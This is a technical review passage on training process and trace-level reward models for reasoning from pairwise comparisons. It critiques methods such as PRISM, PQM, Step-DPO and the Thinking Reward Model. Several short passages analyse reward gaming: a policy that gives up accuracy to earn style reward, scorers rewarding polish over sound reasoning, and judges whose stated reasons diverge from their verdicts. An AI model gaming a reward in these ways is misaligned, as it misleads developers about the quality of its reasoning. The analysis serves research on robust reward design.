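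The training method, PRISM, starts from the 7B PRM that the Qwen team released. Agrawal and colleagues form about 26,000 pairs from PRM800K's human labels and train with the Bradley–Terry loss, which they call a step-contrastive loss. They also use a curriculum, which orders the pairs from easy to hard based on the PRM's own scores. In the main version, training begins with pairs where the correct step scores 0.5 to 1 higher than the other step and moves in stages to pairs where it scores only 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

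The curriculum discards pairs in which the incorrect step scores higher, because Agrawal and colleagues consider them too difficult to learn from reliably. But these pairs include the worst cases of the fault PRISM is meant to correct. Discarding them makes sense if many are mislabeled, or if what the PRM learns from easier pairs carries over to them.

PRISM's scores lie between 0 and 1, which partly makes up for the missing calibration. The gap between the correct and incorrect steps' scores reaches its maximum of 1 only when the correct step scores 1 and the incorrect one scores 0. Training to widen the gap therefore also pushes the scores towards 1 and 0 after every prefix.

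### True statements that come too early

PRISM creates most of its pairs without new labels. It takes a prefix, treats the step that came next as the better one, and uses a later step from the same solution as the worse one. Agrawal and colleagues call this temporal lookahead, and it raises the number of pairs to about 220,000. In their example, a solution to a quadratic equation states the correct final root too early, before the simplifications that lead to it.

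This gives a PRM a signal that labels based on reaching the right answer don't provide. But only some of the steps that came later are incoherent when used as the next step.

| Prefix | Step marked as better | Later step marked as worse | Status of the later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three facts about Pip | "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird." | "Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers." | Incoherent, because it uses a fact not yet derived |
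| The three facts about Pip | "Therefore Pip is a bird." | "Therefore Pip has feathers." | Valid, but fuses two inferences |
| Prices and quantities of apples and pears | "The apples cost £6." | "The pears cost £4." | Valid and atomic, since the order doesn't matter |

The first pair teaches coherence. The second penalizes a valid shortcut, since the three facts already imply that Pip has feathers. Penalizing the shortcut would help a reward model meant to favour atomic steps, but not one meant only to detect errors. The third pair teaches an arbitrary order. Agrawal and colleagues don't report how many of the roughly 194,000 added pairs are of each kind.

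Two features of PRISM limit the damage. The loss only requires the shortcut to score below the smaller step, not to have a low absolute score. The curriculum also removes any pair in which the PRM already scores the later step higher, and some of those later steps are probably good shortcuts. Even so, a search guided by the PRM would tend to choose the smaller step when both were available.

### What PRISM gained

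Agrawal and colleagues tested several versions on PRMBench, the benchmark of planted errors. In the table, the 12,000 pairs are the human-labelled ones left after the curriculum's selection, and the 132,000 also include later steps. The ranges cover PRISM's last two curriculum stages, which had the same overall score.

| Further training of the Qwen PRM | Faulty steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | Circular logic | Missing prerequisite | Overall |
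|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% | 55.0 | 57.7 | 65.5 |
| Pairwise, 12,000 pairs | 60.6% | 7.2% | 63.2 | 61.9 | 67.3 |
| Pointwise, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% | not reported | not reported | 65.6 |
| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% | 63.7–66.0 | 61.1–62.4 | 68.0 |

The last two rows give the clearest evidence for training on comparisons. With the same number of pairs, the PRM accepted 47.1% of faulty steps after PRISM training and 67.0% after pointwise training.

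The evidence that later steps teach coherence is weaker. Training on the 12,000 ordinary pairs alone produced most of the improvement on circular logic and missing prerequisites, the two categories where later steps would be expected to help most. Adding later steps raised the circular-logic score by at most 2.8 points and the missing-prerequisite score by at most 0.5. However, PRMBench may not test judgment of coherence well, because its solutions contain planted errors rather than true statements moved to the wrong place.

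The added pairs mainly made the PRM stricter. It accepted fewer faulty steps, but the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 7.2% to 12.7%. Training on valid shortcuts as negatives or a general shift towards lower scores could cause this. A typical PRMBench solution has about 11 correct steps and two faulty ones. At the rates in the table, the original PRM would misjudge about 1.9 of these 13 steps and PRISM about 2.3.

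Agrawal and colleagues accept this trade because they consider approving a wrong step more harmful than rejecting a right one. They support this with a calculation for best-of-N with a scorer that only accepts or rejects solutions. Let *p* be the share of the policy's solutions that are right, *a* the share of wrong solutions that the scorer accepts, and *b* the share of right solutions that it rejects. With a very large number of solutions, the probability of choosing a right one approaches

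*p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

If the scorer accepts some right solutions and no wrong ones, the limit is 1, however many right ones it rejects. By Agrawal and colleagues' formula, false rejections lower the limit once the scorer makes any false acceptances, although the paper concludes that they only slow the approach to it. With *p* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.5, the limit is 0.46 if the scorer accepts every right solution. If it rejects half of them, the limit is 0.30, no better than choosing at random. Since PRISM still accepts almost half of the faulty steps on PRMBench, its false rejections matter too.

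On the olympiad problems in one of ProcessBench's four parts, the PRM's accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 54.6% to 58.5% by the last reported curriculum stage, while its accuracy on correct ones fell from 85.5% to 72.6%. Across all four parts, the two effects roughly cancelled. The average F1 went from about 73 to 72, so the improvement in F1 claimed in the abstract doesn't appear on this benchmark.

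Agrawal and colleagues report larger gains in choosing answers, up to 33% for best-of-N and 22% for step-by-step search, although their MATH tests used only 100 problems. They also used the scores to train a 1.5B policy. Its accuracy on grade-school problems was 42.5% with PRISM and 31.2% with the original PRM, but it did slightly worse with PRISM on two of the six problem sets. The experiment didn't include a PRM trained pointwise on the same pairs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

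### Ranking all the steps in a solution

A comparison can also use steps from different points in the same solution, rather than alternatives after one prefix. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) takes this approach in its Process Q-value Model (PQM). PQM scores each step by the estimated log-odds of success after it, so a score of 0 means a 50% chance.

They assume an ideal policy with two properties. After a correct prefix, its next step is much more likely to be right than wrong, and it reaches the right answer more often from a correct prefix than from a wrong one. From this they derive an ordering:

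later wrong steps < earlier wrong steps ≪ starting point < earlier correct steps < later correct steps.

For example, suppose the next step is correct with probability 0.9, and the chance of success is 0.8 after a correct step and 0.1 after a wrong one. Before the step, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A correct step raises it by only 0.07, because the policy was already likely to take one, while a wrong step lowers it by 0.63. The ordering therefore has a large gap between wrong steps and the starting point, but only small gaps between successive correct steps.

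If the policy never made a mistake after a correct prefix and never recovered from a wrong one, each step's chance of leading to a correct answer would be 1 or 0. Li and Li show that ordinary pointwise labels would then be exact, which makes pointwise training a special case of their framework.

The ordering holds on average, but not for every step. It requires each correct step to score higher than the correct step before it, but "Pip is a wren, so at least one wren exists" is correct and doesn't make the right answer about feathers more likely. The ordering also fits poorly with traces that recover from mistakes. In the algebra example from the previous section, checking the answer raised the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, but that chance should have fallen if every step after an error counts as wrong.

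PQM's loss extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to ranked lists. For each correct step *c*, it is

*L* = −log [e^*Q*(*c*) / (Σ e^*Q*(*k*) + Σ e^(*Q*(*w*) + ζ))],

where *k* runs over the starting point and all correct steps up to and including *c*, and *w* runs over the wrong steps. The starting point has a term of its own. The margin ζ raises the scores of wrong steps inside the formula, so the PRM has to push them much lower. With ζ = 4, a wrong step that scores −3 counts as if it scored 1. If the only correct step also scores 1, its share of the total is 0.42, compared with 0.72 without the margin.

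Li and Li fix the starting point's score at 0 for every problem. Adding a constant to all the step scores therefore changes this loss, and scores from different problems have a common reference point. But easy and hard problems both start at 50%, so the scores aren't literal probabilities of success.

Li and Li trained their PRM on Math-Shepherd's sampled labels. They used it to choose among 128 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. The table compares it with a PRM trained on the same data with pointwise cross-entropy.

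| Policy that wrote the solutions | One solution | Pointwise PRM | PQM, ζ = 2 | PQM, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.4% | 42.0% | 41.2% | 44.6% |
| MuggleMath-13B | 18.4% | 37.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 37.4% | 39.8% | 51.4% | 47.8% |

The 11.6-point gain that Li and Li emphasize comes from the last row. With ζ = 4, PQM beat the pointwise PRM for all three policies, but by only 2.6 and 2.0 points for the first two. With ζ = 2, it did worse for those two. Guiding a step-by-step search with PQM instead of the pointwise PRM raised accuracy by about 5 points for each of two smaller policies.

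The margin accounts for much of the benefit. Without it, in a test with slightly less training data, accuracy for the first two policies fell to 36.4% and 28.0%, well below the pointwise PRM's results. Li and Li also tried ranking the wrong steps against one another, as their theorem suggests, but this generally did worse. They attribute this to the training data, in which every step after the first error is automatically labeled wrong.

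One of their examples shows that such labels don't record whether a step follows from the line before it. A solution reaches *x*² − 8*x* + 16 = 11 − 2*x*, subtracts 11 from both sides and loses a minus sign, writing *x*² − 8*x* + 5 = 2*x*. PQM's estimated chance of success drops from 0.48 to 0.004 at that step, while the pointwise PRM's estimate falls only from 0.85 to 0.63. The next line, *x*² − 10*x* + 5 = 0, follows correctly from the mistaken one. The line after that factors the expression as (*x* − 5)(*x* − 1), which is wrong because that product is *x*² − 6*x* + 5, the expression the solution would have reached without the sign error. PQM gives these two lines 0.004 and 0.002. Its scores clearly mark the first error but barely distinguish a valid inference based on a false premise from an invalid inference.

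### Training the policy without a separate scorer

Preference pairs can also train the policy directly. Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies direct preference optimization (DPO) to single steps. The formula for the best policy under a reward with a penalty can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy:

*r* = β log [π(*s*) / π_ref(*s*)] + a constant that depends only on the prefix.

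Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss removes the constant, because both steps follow the same prefix. What remains is

*L* = −log σ(β log [π(*s*₊) / π_ref(*s*₊)] − β log [π(*s*₋) / π_ref(*s*₋)]).

Adding the same constant to the scores of both steps does not change the comparison loss. This leaves the scores of a process reward model (PRM) uncalibrated, but it also allows developers to train a policy on the comparisons without a PRM. The loss is 0.693 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.626 if training doubles the probability of the better step and halves that of the worse one.

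In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) share the R1 team's worries about reward hacking and retraining, and use Step-DPO to avoid a separate PRM. They train two policies with this loss, one that plans the next step and another that writes it out. To make a pair, they generate two candidates after the same prefix and estimate how often each leads to the right answer. They keep the pair only if one estimate is at least about 1.5 times the other.

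The preferences still contain errors without the scorer. Xiong and colleagues base each estimate on eight completions. If the estimates were simple success rates, a step with three successes and one with two would be enough to form a preference pair, but two equally good steps could easily differ that much by chance. Their method weights the completions, so the exact numbers differ, but the estimates still come from a small sample.

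### Who decides which step is better

A language model can compare the candidates by reading them instead of completing them. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the policy acts as its own judge. It writes six candidates for the next step and compares them two at a time, as in a tournament. Each candidate's score is the number of others it beats:

score(*i*) = Σ *O*(*i*, *j*) over all *j* ≠ *i*,

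where *O*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the judge prefers *i* to *j* and 0 otherwise. The candidates with the most and fewest wins form a pair for step-by-step DPO, and the solution continues from the winner. If all six have the same number of wins, the system discards the previous step and tries again from there.

The team first trained the judge on about 4,200 comparisons. A PRM chose the best and worst candidates for each comparison, and OpenAI's o1 wrote the explanations. The 7B model's accuracy on 500 held-out pairs rose from 57.2% to 92.8%. But that test was fairly easy, because the team had kept only pairs on which o1 agreed with the PRM and gave the same verdict when the candidates were swapped, which probably removed most of the closely matched pairs.

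Zhang and colleagues prefer comparisons to numerical ratings because, in their test, GPT-4o agreed with people much more often when comparing two steps (0.88) than when scoring a solution (0.32). But the comparisons involved single steps and the ratings involved whole solutions, so the test doesn't show how much of the higher agreement came from comparing.

A single verdict on which step is better can hide a trade-off, for example when one step is more accurate but the other is better explained. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling*, score each candidate on several criteria and form a pair only when one candidate Pareto-dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If candidate A scores 4 and 5 on two criteria and B scores 3 and 5, A dominates B, so the method can pair them. If C scores 5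 and 2, neither A nor C dominates the other, so the method can't pair those two.

DG-PRM derives its criteria from examples instead of starting with a fixed list. A language model compares good and bad outputs and explains the differences, and the system organizes these explanations into a tree of general and specific criteria. For each new step, it selects the relevant criteria, about four on average. On four question-answering datasets, choosing pairs of candidates by Pareto dominance gave accuracies 1.8 to 4.0 points higher than pairing the highest-scoring candidate with a random one.

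The selected criteria also improved error detection on PRMBench. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the score rose from 65.2 to 72.3 on circular logic and from 63.2 to 71.0 on missing prerequisites. The score for false statements rose less, from 74.8 to 80.1, so the criteria seem to help somewhat more in detecting errors in how steps relate to each other. But these results only cover judging steps, and don't test what a policy learns from the resulting pairs.

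Coherence and atomicity affect training only if they influence which step counts as better.

| Source of the pairs | What makes a step better | Coherence | Atomicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, human labels | Correct and appropriate in context | Partly | Only through a limit on computations that are hard to verify |
| PRISM, later steps | It came next in the solution | Yes, mixed with arbitrary order | Indirectly, by penalizing shortcuts |
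| PQM | The right answer is still reachable | No | No |
| Xiong and colleagues | It leads to the right answer more often | No | No |
| Process-based Self-Rewarding | "Correctness and helpfulness" | Not named | Not named |
| DG-PRM | Criteria taken from a judge's explanations | If the judge mentions it | If the judge mentions it |

None of these methods deliberately pairs a valid fused step with its atomic version, even though such a comparison could express a preference for the atomic version without labeling either step wrong.

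The self-rewarding experiment suggests that steps can grow longer when nothing in the comparison favours small ones. After three rounds of preference training, the 72B policy's average accuracy on six problem sets rose from 55.9% to 60.6%, although about four fifths of that gain came from two competitions with only 30 and 40 problems. On MATH problems, its solutions went from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average length of a step rose from 61 to 97. The total amount of text barely changed, so the policy was mostly dividing it into fewer, larger steps. The prompt tells the judge to ignore length, but a step that makes several inferences can easily look more helpful than one that makes a single inference.

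## Training on comparisons between whole reasoning traces

Some faults are visible only across several steps. A trace can return three times to a question it has already settled, or contain a second line of argument without a stated outcome, even though each line is a correct next step. To penalise such faults, developers compare complete traces. The reward model gives each trace one score, *R*, and training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the gap between the scores of the better and the worse trace. The hard part is deciding which of two long traces is better.

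Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated these decisions in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*. They used the results to train a trace-level reward model called the Thinking Reward Model.

### Turning a trace into a graph

The procedure first splits the trace at words that often open a new step, such as "so", "but" and "therefore", which Zhang and colleagues chose by hand from the most frequent ones. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then links each step to earlier ones by judging whether it continues from the previous line, returns to an earlier point, or merges the results of several branches. Every link runs from an earlier step to a later one, so the result is a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of arrows in which no path leads back to its start. To keep the prompts short, the procedure gives DeepSeek-V3.2 only the steps on the current branch and the last step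 of each other branch to choose from. It then collapses each unbranched run of steps into one node.

In one example trace, the model differentiates *x*³*e*ˣ from the limit definition, rechecks one of the limits, confirms the result with the product rule, and concludes that both methods agree. The derivation and the two checks become separate nodes, each with an arrow to the conclusion.

These arrows don't record which premises a step uses. The prompt tells DeepSeek-V3.2 to prefer "continue" when in doubt, and "continue" links the step to the line before it. If "Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers" came before the derivation of "Pip is a bird", the graph could easily be the same simple chain as for the correct order. The graph shows detours and restarts well, but the judge still has to find missing premises by reading the text.

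### Comparing two traces

DeepSeek-V3.2 compares traces on four dimensions, using two extracts from each graph. The first is an outline that summarizes each node in one sentence and tags it with its depth, parents and children. The second is the full text of the main path, which is the node with the final answer and every node that leads to it. The main path includes checks that feed into the conclusion but not abandoned attempts.

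| Dimension | Question for the judge | Extract |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-efficiency | Does the trace avoid needless branches, restarts and checks? | Outline |
| Macro-effectiveness | Is the overall argument coherent and aimed at the problem? | Outline |
| Micro-efficiency | Do individual steps avoid repetition and filler? | Main path |
| Micro-effectiveness | Are individual steps valid and consistent with each other? | Main path |

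For each dimension, DeepSeek-V3.2 picks a trace or declares a tie, and gives a short reason. In a final prompt, it receives the four verdicts, their reasons and both complete traces, and gives an overall verdict. It repeats the comparison several times with the traces in each order, because judges can favour a text for its position. Zhang and colleagues discard ties and pairs with inconsistent verdicts. This removed roughly a fifth of the 130,000 or so comparisons, leaving 103,000 training pairs and 1,500 validation pairs. They put the cost of building the dataset at about $5,000.

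None of the four dimensions covers whether a step applies a single inference. Under micro-effectiveness, the judge should prefer traces that explain each leap, which counts against fused steps, but under micro-efficiency it should penalise "bursts of short, low-content steps", which could count against atomic ones. Whether the scorer favours atomic steps therefore depends on how DeepSeek-V3.2 balanced the two instructions, which the study doesn't measure.

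The traces came from 64,000 mathematics and science problems with checkable answers. Seven open models from three families each wrote four traces per problem, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those with correct answers. The scorer is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. It scores the plain text of a trace without the graph, which was used only to make the training labels.

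### How reliable the labels are

To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues had three human experts and three other language models judge 400 of the pairs. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with 90.0% of the labels, GPT-5.4 with 93.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 with 89.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 86.3%. The labels are therefore unlikely to reflect only the quirks of DeepSeek-V3.2. But Zhang and colleagues don't report how many pairs the raters called ties, and a tie also contradicts the label.

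The raters might also have agreed because of something simple, such as length. Two of the four dimensions penalise wasted text, so the shorter trace may often win. The study doesn't test how often picking the shorter trace would match the labels.

On the validation pairs, the Thinking Reward Model did much better than three alternatives. These included ReasonFlux-PRM, a PRM designed for long traces, and DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to judge the raw traces without a graph.

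| Scorer | Agrees with label | Tie | Disagrees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Reward Model | 1,326 | 0 | 171 | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 on raw traces | 1,176 | 232 | 89 | 78.6% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 935 | 0 | 562 | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 693 | 0 | 804 | 46.3% |

The same procedure produced both the training and validation labels, so this test mainly measures how well each scorer reproduces the judge's preferences. The Qwen team's PRM did slightly worse than chance. Both traces in every pair reach the right answer, so a model trained to find mistakes has less evidence for choosing between them.

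The second row also shows that DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same verdict without the graph on 1,176 of the 1,497 pairs, so the graph can have decided or reversed only about one label in five. Zhang and colleagues argue that many of the ties are between traces that differ in organisation rather than in the content of their steps, and that the graph makes this difference visible. That is plausible, but they didn't train a scorer on labels made without the graph, so we don't know whether the extra labels improve the scorer.

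### What the scores improved

The gain of up to 19.3 percentage points comes from choosing among solutions. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B was right 44.7% of the time with one solution per problem and 64.0% of the time when the Thinking Reward Model chose among 16. The baseline is a single attempt, not another way of choosing among 16 solutions. The published comparisons also leave out majority voting, which matched or beat several PRMs in earlier studies.

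Gains were smaller for stronger models. On AIME 2025, choosing among 16 solutions raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 80.0% to 86.7% and Qwen3-235B's from 71.3% to 78.7%. The better of the two PRMs reached 84.7% and 76.7%. Zhang and colleagues repeated each test five times, so a two-point lead means three more correct answers out of 150.

For reinforcement learning, they combined the score with an answer check:

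*r* = *v* · [1 − α + α · σ(*R*)],

where *v* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, σ is the logistic function, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a right one earns between 0.8 and 1, depending on the trace.

The table gives average accuracy after training, with five benchmarks in each group. "Science and general" covers difficult questions from many subjects.

| Policy | Benchmarks | Answer check only | With ReasonFlux-PRM | With Thinking Reward Model |
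|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science and general | 17.3% | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 32.5% | 33.3% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Science and general | 27.9% | 30.1% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 44.0% | 44.5% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Science and general | 27.9% | 29.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mathematics | 20.4% | 23.2% | 24.2% |

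The largest gain over the answer check, 3.9 points, is for Llama on the science and general benchmarks. The lead over ReasonFlux-PRM is smaller, from 1.0 to 2.4 points. The improvement appears in all six rows, which is encouraging, but the study reports no repeated training runs, and all three policy models are small.

The weight α also matters. With α = 0.8, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 28.1% and 43.8%, about the same as with the answer check alone. The training algorithm samples eight responses to each problem, and if all eight answers are right, the scorer determines the entire training signal for that problem, however small α is. This is because the algorithm subtracts the average reward of the eight responses from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. α scales both the differences and the standard deviation, so it cancels out.

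Zhang and colleagues also claim to prove that the combined reward has the same optimal policies as the answer check, but the proof doesn't hold. Suppose two traces reach the right answer, and σ(*R*) is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The answer check gives both 1, so a policy that always writes either one is optimal. The combined reward gives them 0.98 and 0.90, so only the policy that always writes the first remains optimal. The proof relies on a theorem about added rewards that cancel over a complete trace, but the reward added here leaves a bonus at the end.

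A policy that can't perfect both accuracy and style could earn more reward by giving up some accuracy. For example, a policy that is always right with σ(*R*) = 0.1 earns an average reward of 0.82, while one that is right 90% of the time with σ(*R*) = 0.9 earns 0.88.

### Leaving out wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues kept only traces with correct answers because, in early trials, wrong answers made the comparisons inconsistent. DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes had to choose between a well-reasoned trace with a wrong answer caused by a small slip and a trace that reached the right answer through an illogical shortcut. Because a program can already check the answer, they had the scorer judge only the reasoning.

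Filtering traces for right answers appears to keep many with flawed reasoning and discard some with sound reasoning. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to classify the reasoning in about 33,000 solutions to programming problems, all with code that followed the stated plan. The model labeled the reasoning as flawed in 62% of the solutions that passed every test, and found no flaw in 34% of those that failed. It probably missed some errors in the failed solutions, because code that follows a sound plan should usually pass.

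Zhang and colleagues give an example of a flawed trace with a correct answer. The problem has three equations in *x*, *y* and *z*. The trace multiplies them together, wrongly cancels *xyz* and gets 1 = 2^(13/12). It rejects this result as impossible, starts again and reaches the correct answer, 33. A second trace reaches 33 without making the mistake. Because both answers are the same, comparing the traces can teach a scorer to prefer sound steps without relying on the answer.

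But the training data contain no mistakes that led to a wrong final answer. In every trace with a mistake, the model corrected it, a second mistake cancelled it, or the answer didn't depend on it. This matters less in reinforcement learning, because the answer check gives traces with wrong answers zero whatever their score. In best-of-N, however, the scorer has to rank traces with right and wrong answers against each other, which its training never covered.

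The AIME results show that it can do this to some extent. One possible reason is that traces that wander and repeat themselves are also more likely to end in a wrong answer. If that explains most of the gain, a short, well-organised trace with one false step could still score highly. Measuring how the scorer rates such traces would help settle this, but the study reports only the accuracy of the chosen answers.

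### Improved and degraded versions of one trace

Another way to make pairs is to edit a single trace, so the edit determines the label and no judge has to compare the results. Fan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B write reasoning for programming problems, then rewrite each trace twice, once to improve it and once to add flaws. The edits target factual accuracy, logical rigour and coherence.

| To improve the trace | To degrade the trace |
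|---|---|
| Correct a factual error | Introduce a factual error |
| Remove redundant steps | Add irrelevant or misleading steps |
| Finish an incomplete argument | Stop before the conclusion |
| Add missing intermediate steps | Remove a key intermediate step |
| Put the steps in a clearer order | Reverse cause and effect or scramble the order |

The edits in the last two rows come close to targeting atomicity and coherence. Removing a key step can leave a valid step that merges two inferences, and scrambling the order can make the trace incoherent. The step-level methods mostly lacked such pairs. But the rewriting model selects the edits and may combine several, so the scorer learns a general preference for the improved version rather than a separate measure of each quality.

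The improved version of a trace ranks above the original, and the original above the degraded version, which gives three pairs for comparison. Fan and colleagues trained a 7B scorer on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, then used the scorer to train a 7B coding policy. As with the Thinking Reward Model, a trace received the extra reward only if its code passed the tests. Average accuracy across the coding benchmarks was 58.5%, compared with 54.9% after training on test results and format alone.

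### Learning the quality or the editing

A scorer trained on edited traces might learn to recognise signs of editing instead of good reasoning. An improved trace may have smoother transitions and tidier headings, while a degraded one may have a slightly awkward sentence where the flaw was inserted. If the original was already sound, the improved version may differ only in wording and formatting, and training on that pair would teach the scorer to prefer polish.

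A scorer can't judge all three kinds of pair correctly just by detecting whether a model rewrote the trace, because the correct choice is the rewritten text in one kind of pair and the original in another. But a scorer that recognised polish could rank all three versions correctly without following the argument.

Fan and colleagues checked for a related problem, that the scorer might rely on the style of the model that wrote its training traces. They replaced half of these traces with ones written by Llama-3.1-70B and compared the resulting scorer with the original on three tests: their own benchmark of reasoning traces for coding problems, and the code and mathematics parts of RewardBench, an existing set of paired solutions.

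| Training data for the 7B scorer | Reasoning traces | RewardBench code | RewardBench mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 43.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen and Llama traces | 55.3% | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| Qwen traces only | 62.6% | 88.6% | 99.8% |

Mixing the writers made the scorer worse on all three tests. Fan and colleagues suggest that the stronger writer produced cleaner pairs and that mixing styles added noise. The drop in the first column may have another cause, because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also wrote the traces in that benchmark. A scorer that relied on this model's habits would do well there and lose accuracy when half of its training data came from another model. The drop on RewardBench fits Fan and colleagues' explanation better, since its solutions came from other sources. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the pairs' quality from the effect of their style.

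The best evidence that the scorer learned something about reasoning is its result on the 219 pairs in the benchmark of reasoning traces. Nobody had edited these traces, so the scorer couldn't use signs of editing to rank them. GPT-4o and two of the researchers had checked which reasoning was sound. The scorer ranked about 137 pairs correctly, up from 118 before training. That is better than chance but far from the near-perfect score on RewardBench mathematics. A scorer trained on numerical ratings instead of pairs ranked about 126 correctly, but with so few pairs, the 11-pair difference could be chance.

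Rewording traces without changing their logic would test this more directly. If the scores changed, the scorer would be responding to wording. The same test would be useful for the Thinking Reward Model, whose training traces came from seven models with different styles.

### How credit divides among the steps

A preference between two traces shows which is better overall, but not which steps made it better. This matters if a developer wants to derive step scores from trace comparisons. Suppose a trace's score is the sum of its step scores, and compare these two traces about Pip:

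| Trace and step | Division A | Division B |
|---|---|---|
| **Better:** "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird." | 1 | 0 |
| "Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers." | 1 | 2 |
| *Total* | *2* | *2* |
| **Worse:** "Pip is a wren, so Pip is a bird." | 1 | 0 |
| "All birds can sing." | −1 | 0 |
| "Pip is a bird, so Pip has feathers." | 1 | 1 |
| *Total* | *1* | *1* |

Division A gives the unsupported claim about singing the only negative score. Division B gives it 0, the same as the sound step before it, and puts all the credit on the last line. The gap between the traces is 1 in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same preference, with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 either way, so training does not favor A over B.

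More comparisons between complete traces don't help. Let φₜ be any number assigned to the prefix that ends at step *t*, with φ equal to 0 at the start and end of every trace. Replace each step score *r*ₜ with

*r*ₜ + φₜ − φₜ₋₁.

The φ terms cancel in the sum of the scores, as in the progress sum, so the total stays the same for every complete trace. Division B is Division A with φ = −1 after the first step and 0 everywhere else. Infinitely many such divisions exist, and they all fit the preferences equally well.

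Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem when training a simulated robot to navigate around obstacles. People compared pairs of routes, but the robot needed a reward at every moment. To narrow down the possibilities, Nayak and colleagues added a penalty for large rewards and for sudden changes between neighbouring moments:

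(average of *r*ₜ²) + (average of (*r*ₜ₊₁ − *r*ₜ)²).

This makes sense for a robot's path, which people generally want to be smooth, but in reasoning it could hide an error. For the worse trace about Pip, the penalty is 5 for Division A, 0.83 for Division B, and 0.11 if all three steps score one third. The penalty therefore favours spreading the blame over the whole trace, even though only one line is at fault.

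Nayak and colleagues also asked people for the reasons behind their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness", and trained the reward model to predict them. These reasons show which qualities matter, but each still applies to a whole route rather than a moment in it.

Step labels would solve the problem directly, but scoring larger segments separately would solve part of it. In *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that answers questions about images. They split each response into a description of the image and the reasoning that follows, scored the two parts, and gave more weight in training to the part whose scores differed more between the better and worse responses. The scores determine how credit is divided between the two parts, but not how it is divided among the steps within the reasoning.

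The Thinking Reward Model avoids the issue by giving one score to the whole trace. Reinforcement learning therefore encourages a false step in a highly rated trace as much as the sound steps around it. A developer could score each prefix and treat the change in score after each step as that step's contribution, but the model was trained only on complete traces, so its scores for unfinished ones may not be reliable.

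### Right verdicts for different reasons

The comparisons above depend on judges, and a judge can choose the better text for a poor reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general preference data rather than reasoning traces, using comparisons in which human experts had explained their choices. GPT-5 broke each explanation into separate points, such as "Response A exceeds the length limit". Each judge under test had to choose a response and list its five main reasons, and another language model matched these to the human points. No reason could match more than one point. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of human points that a judge's reasons matched.

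In one example, the task was to write advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the response that the expert had preferred. o3 identified that the other response exceeded the limit and never named the game, and it covered three of the expert's four points. o3-mini covered none of them and cited the emojis and the heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths without checking the length.

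Among the 19 models, some with similar accuracy gave very different reasons for their choices. For example, o3-mini and o3 chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Changing the model that did the matching barely affected the scores.

A low score doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are bad. The judge may have found a real fault that the expert didn't mention, and five reasons can't cover all the points in a seven-point explanation. Wang and colleagues call the mismatch "deceptive alignment", but their evidence shows only that the stated reasons differ, not that the judge tried to deceive. The o3-mini example is still worrying, because a judge that trusts a heading about length would choose wrongly whenever the heading was false.

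Their remedy is to reward a judge for its reasons as well as its verdict. During training, the reward is

*R*(reasons) × *R*(verdict),

where *R*(verdict) is 1 if the judge picks the preferred response and 0 otherwise. *R*(reasons) is higher when more of the judge's reasons match human points and when the matching ones come first. To calculate it, take the share of reasons so far that match at each matching position, add these shares, and divide by the number of human points. With four human points and matches in positions 1, 2 and 4, the result is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/4, or about 0.69. If the matches are in positions 3, 4 and 5, it is only 0.36. A judge with the right verdict and no matching reasons gets nothing.

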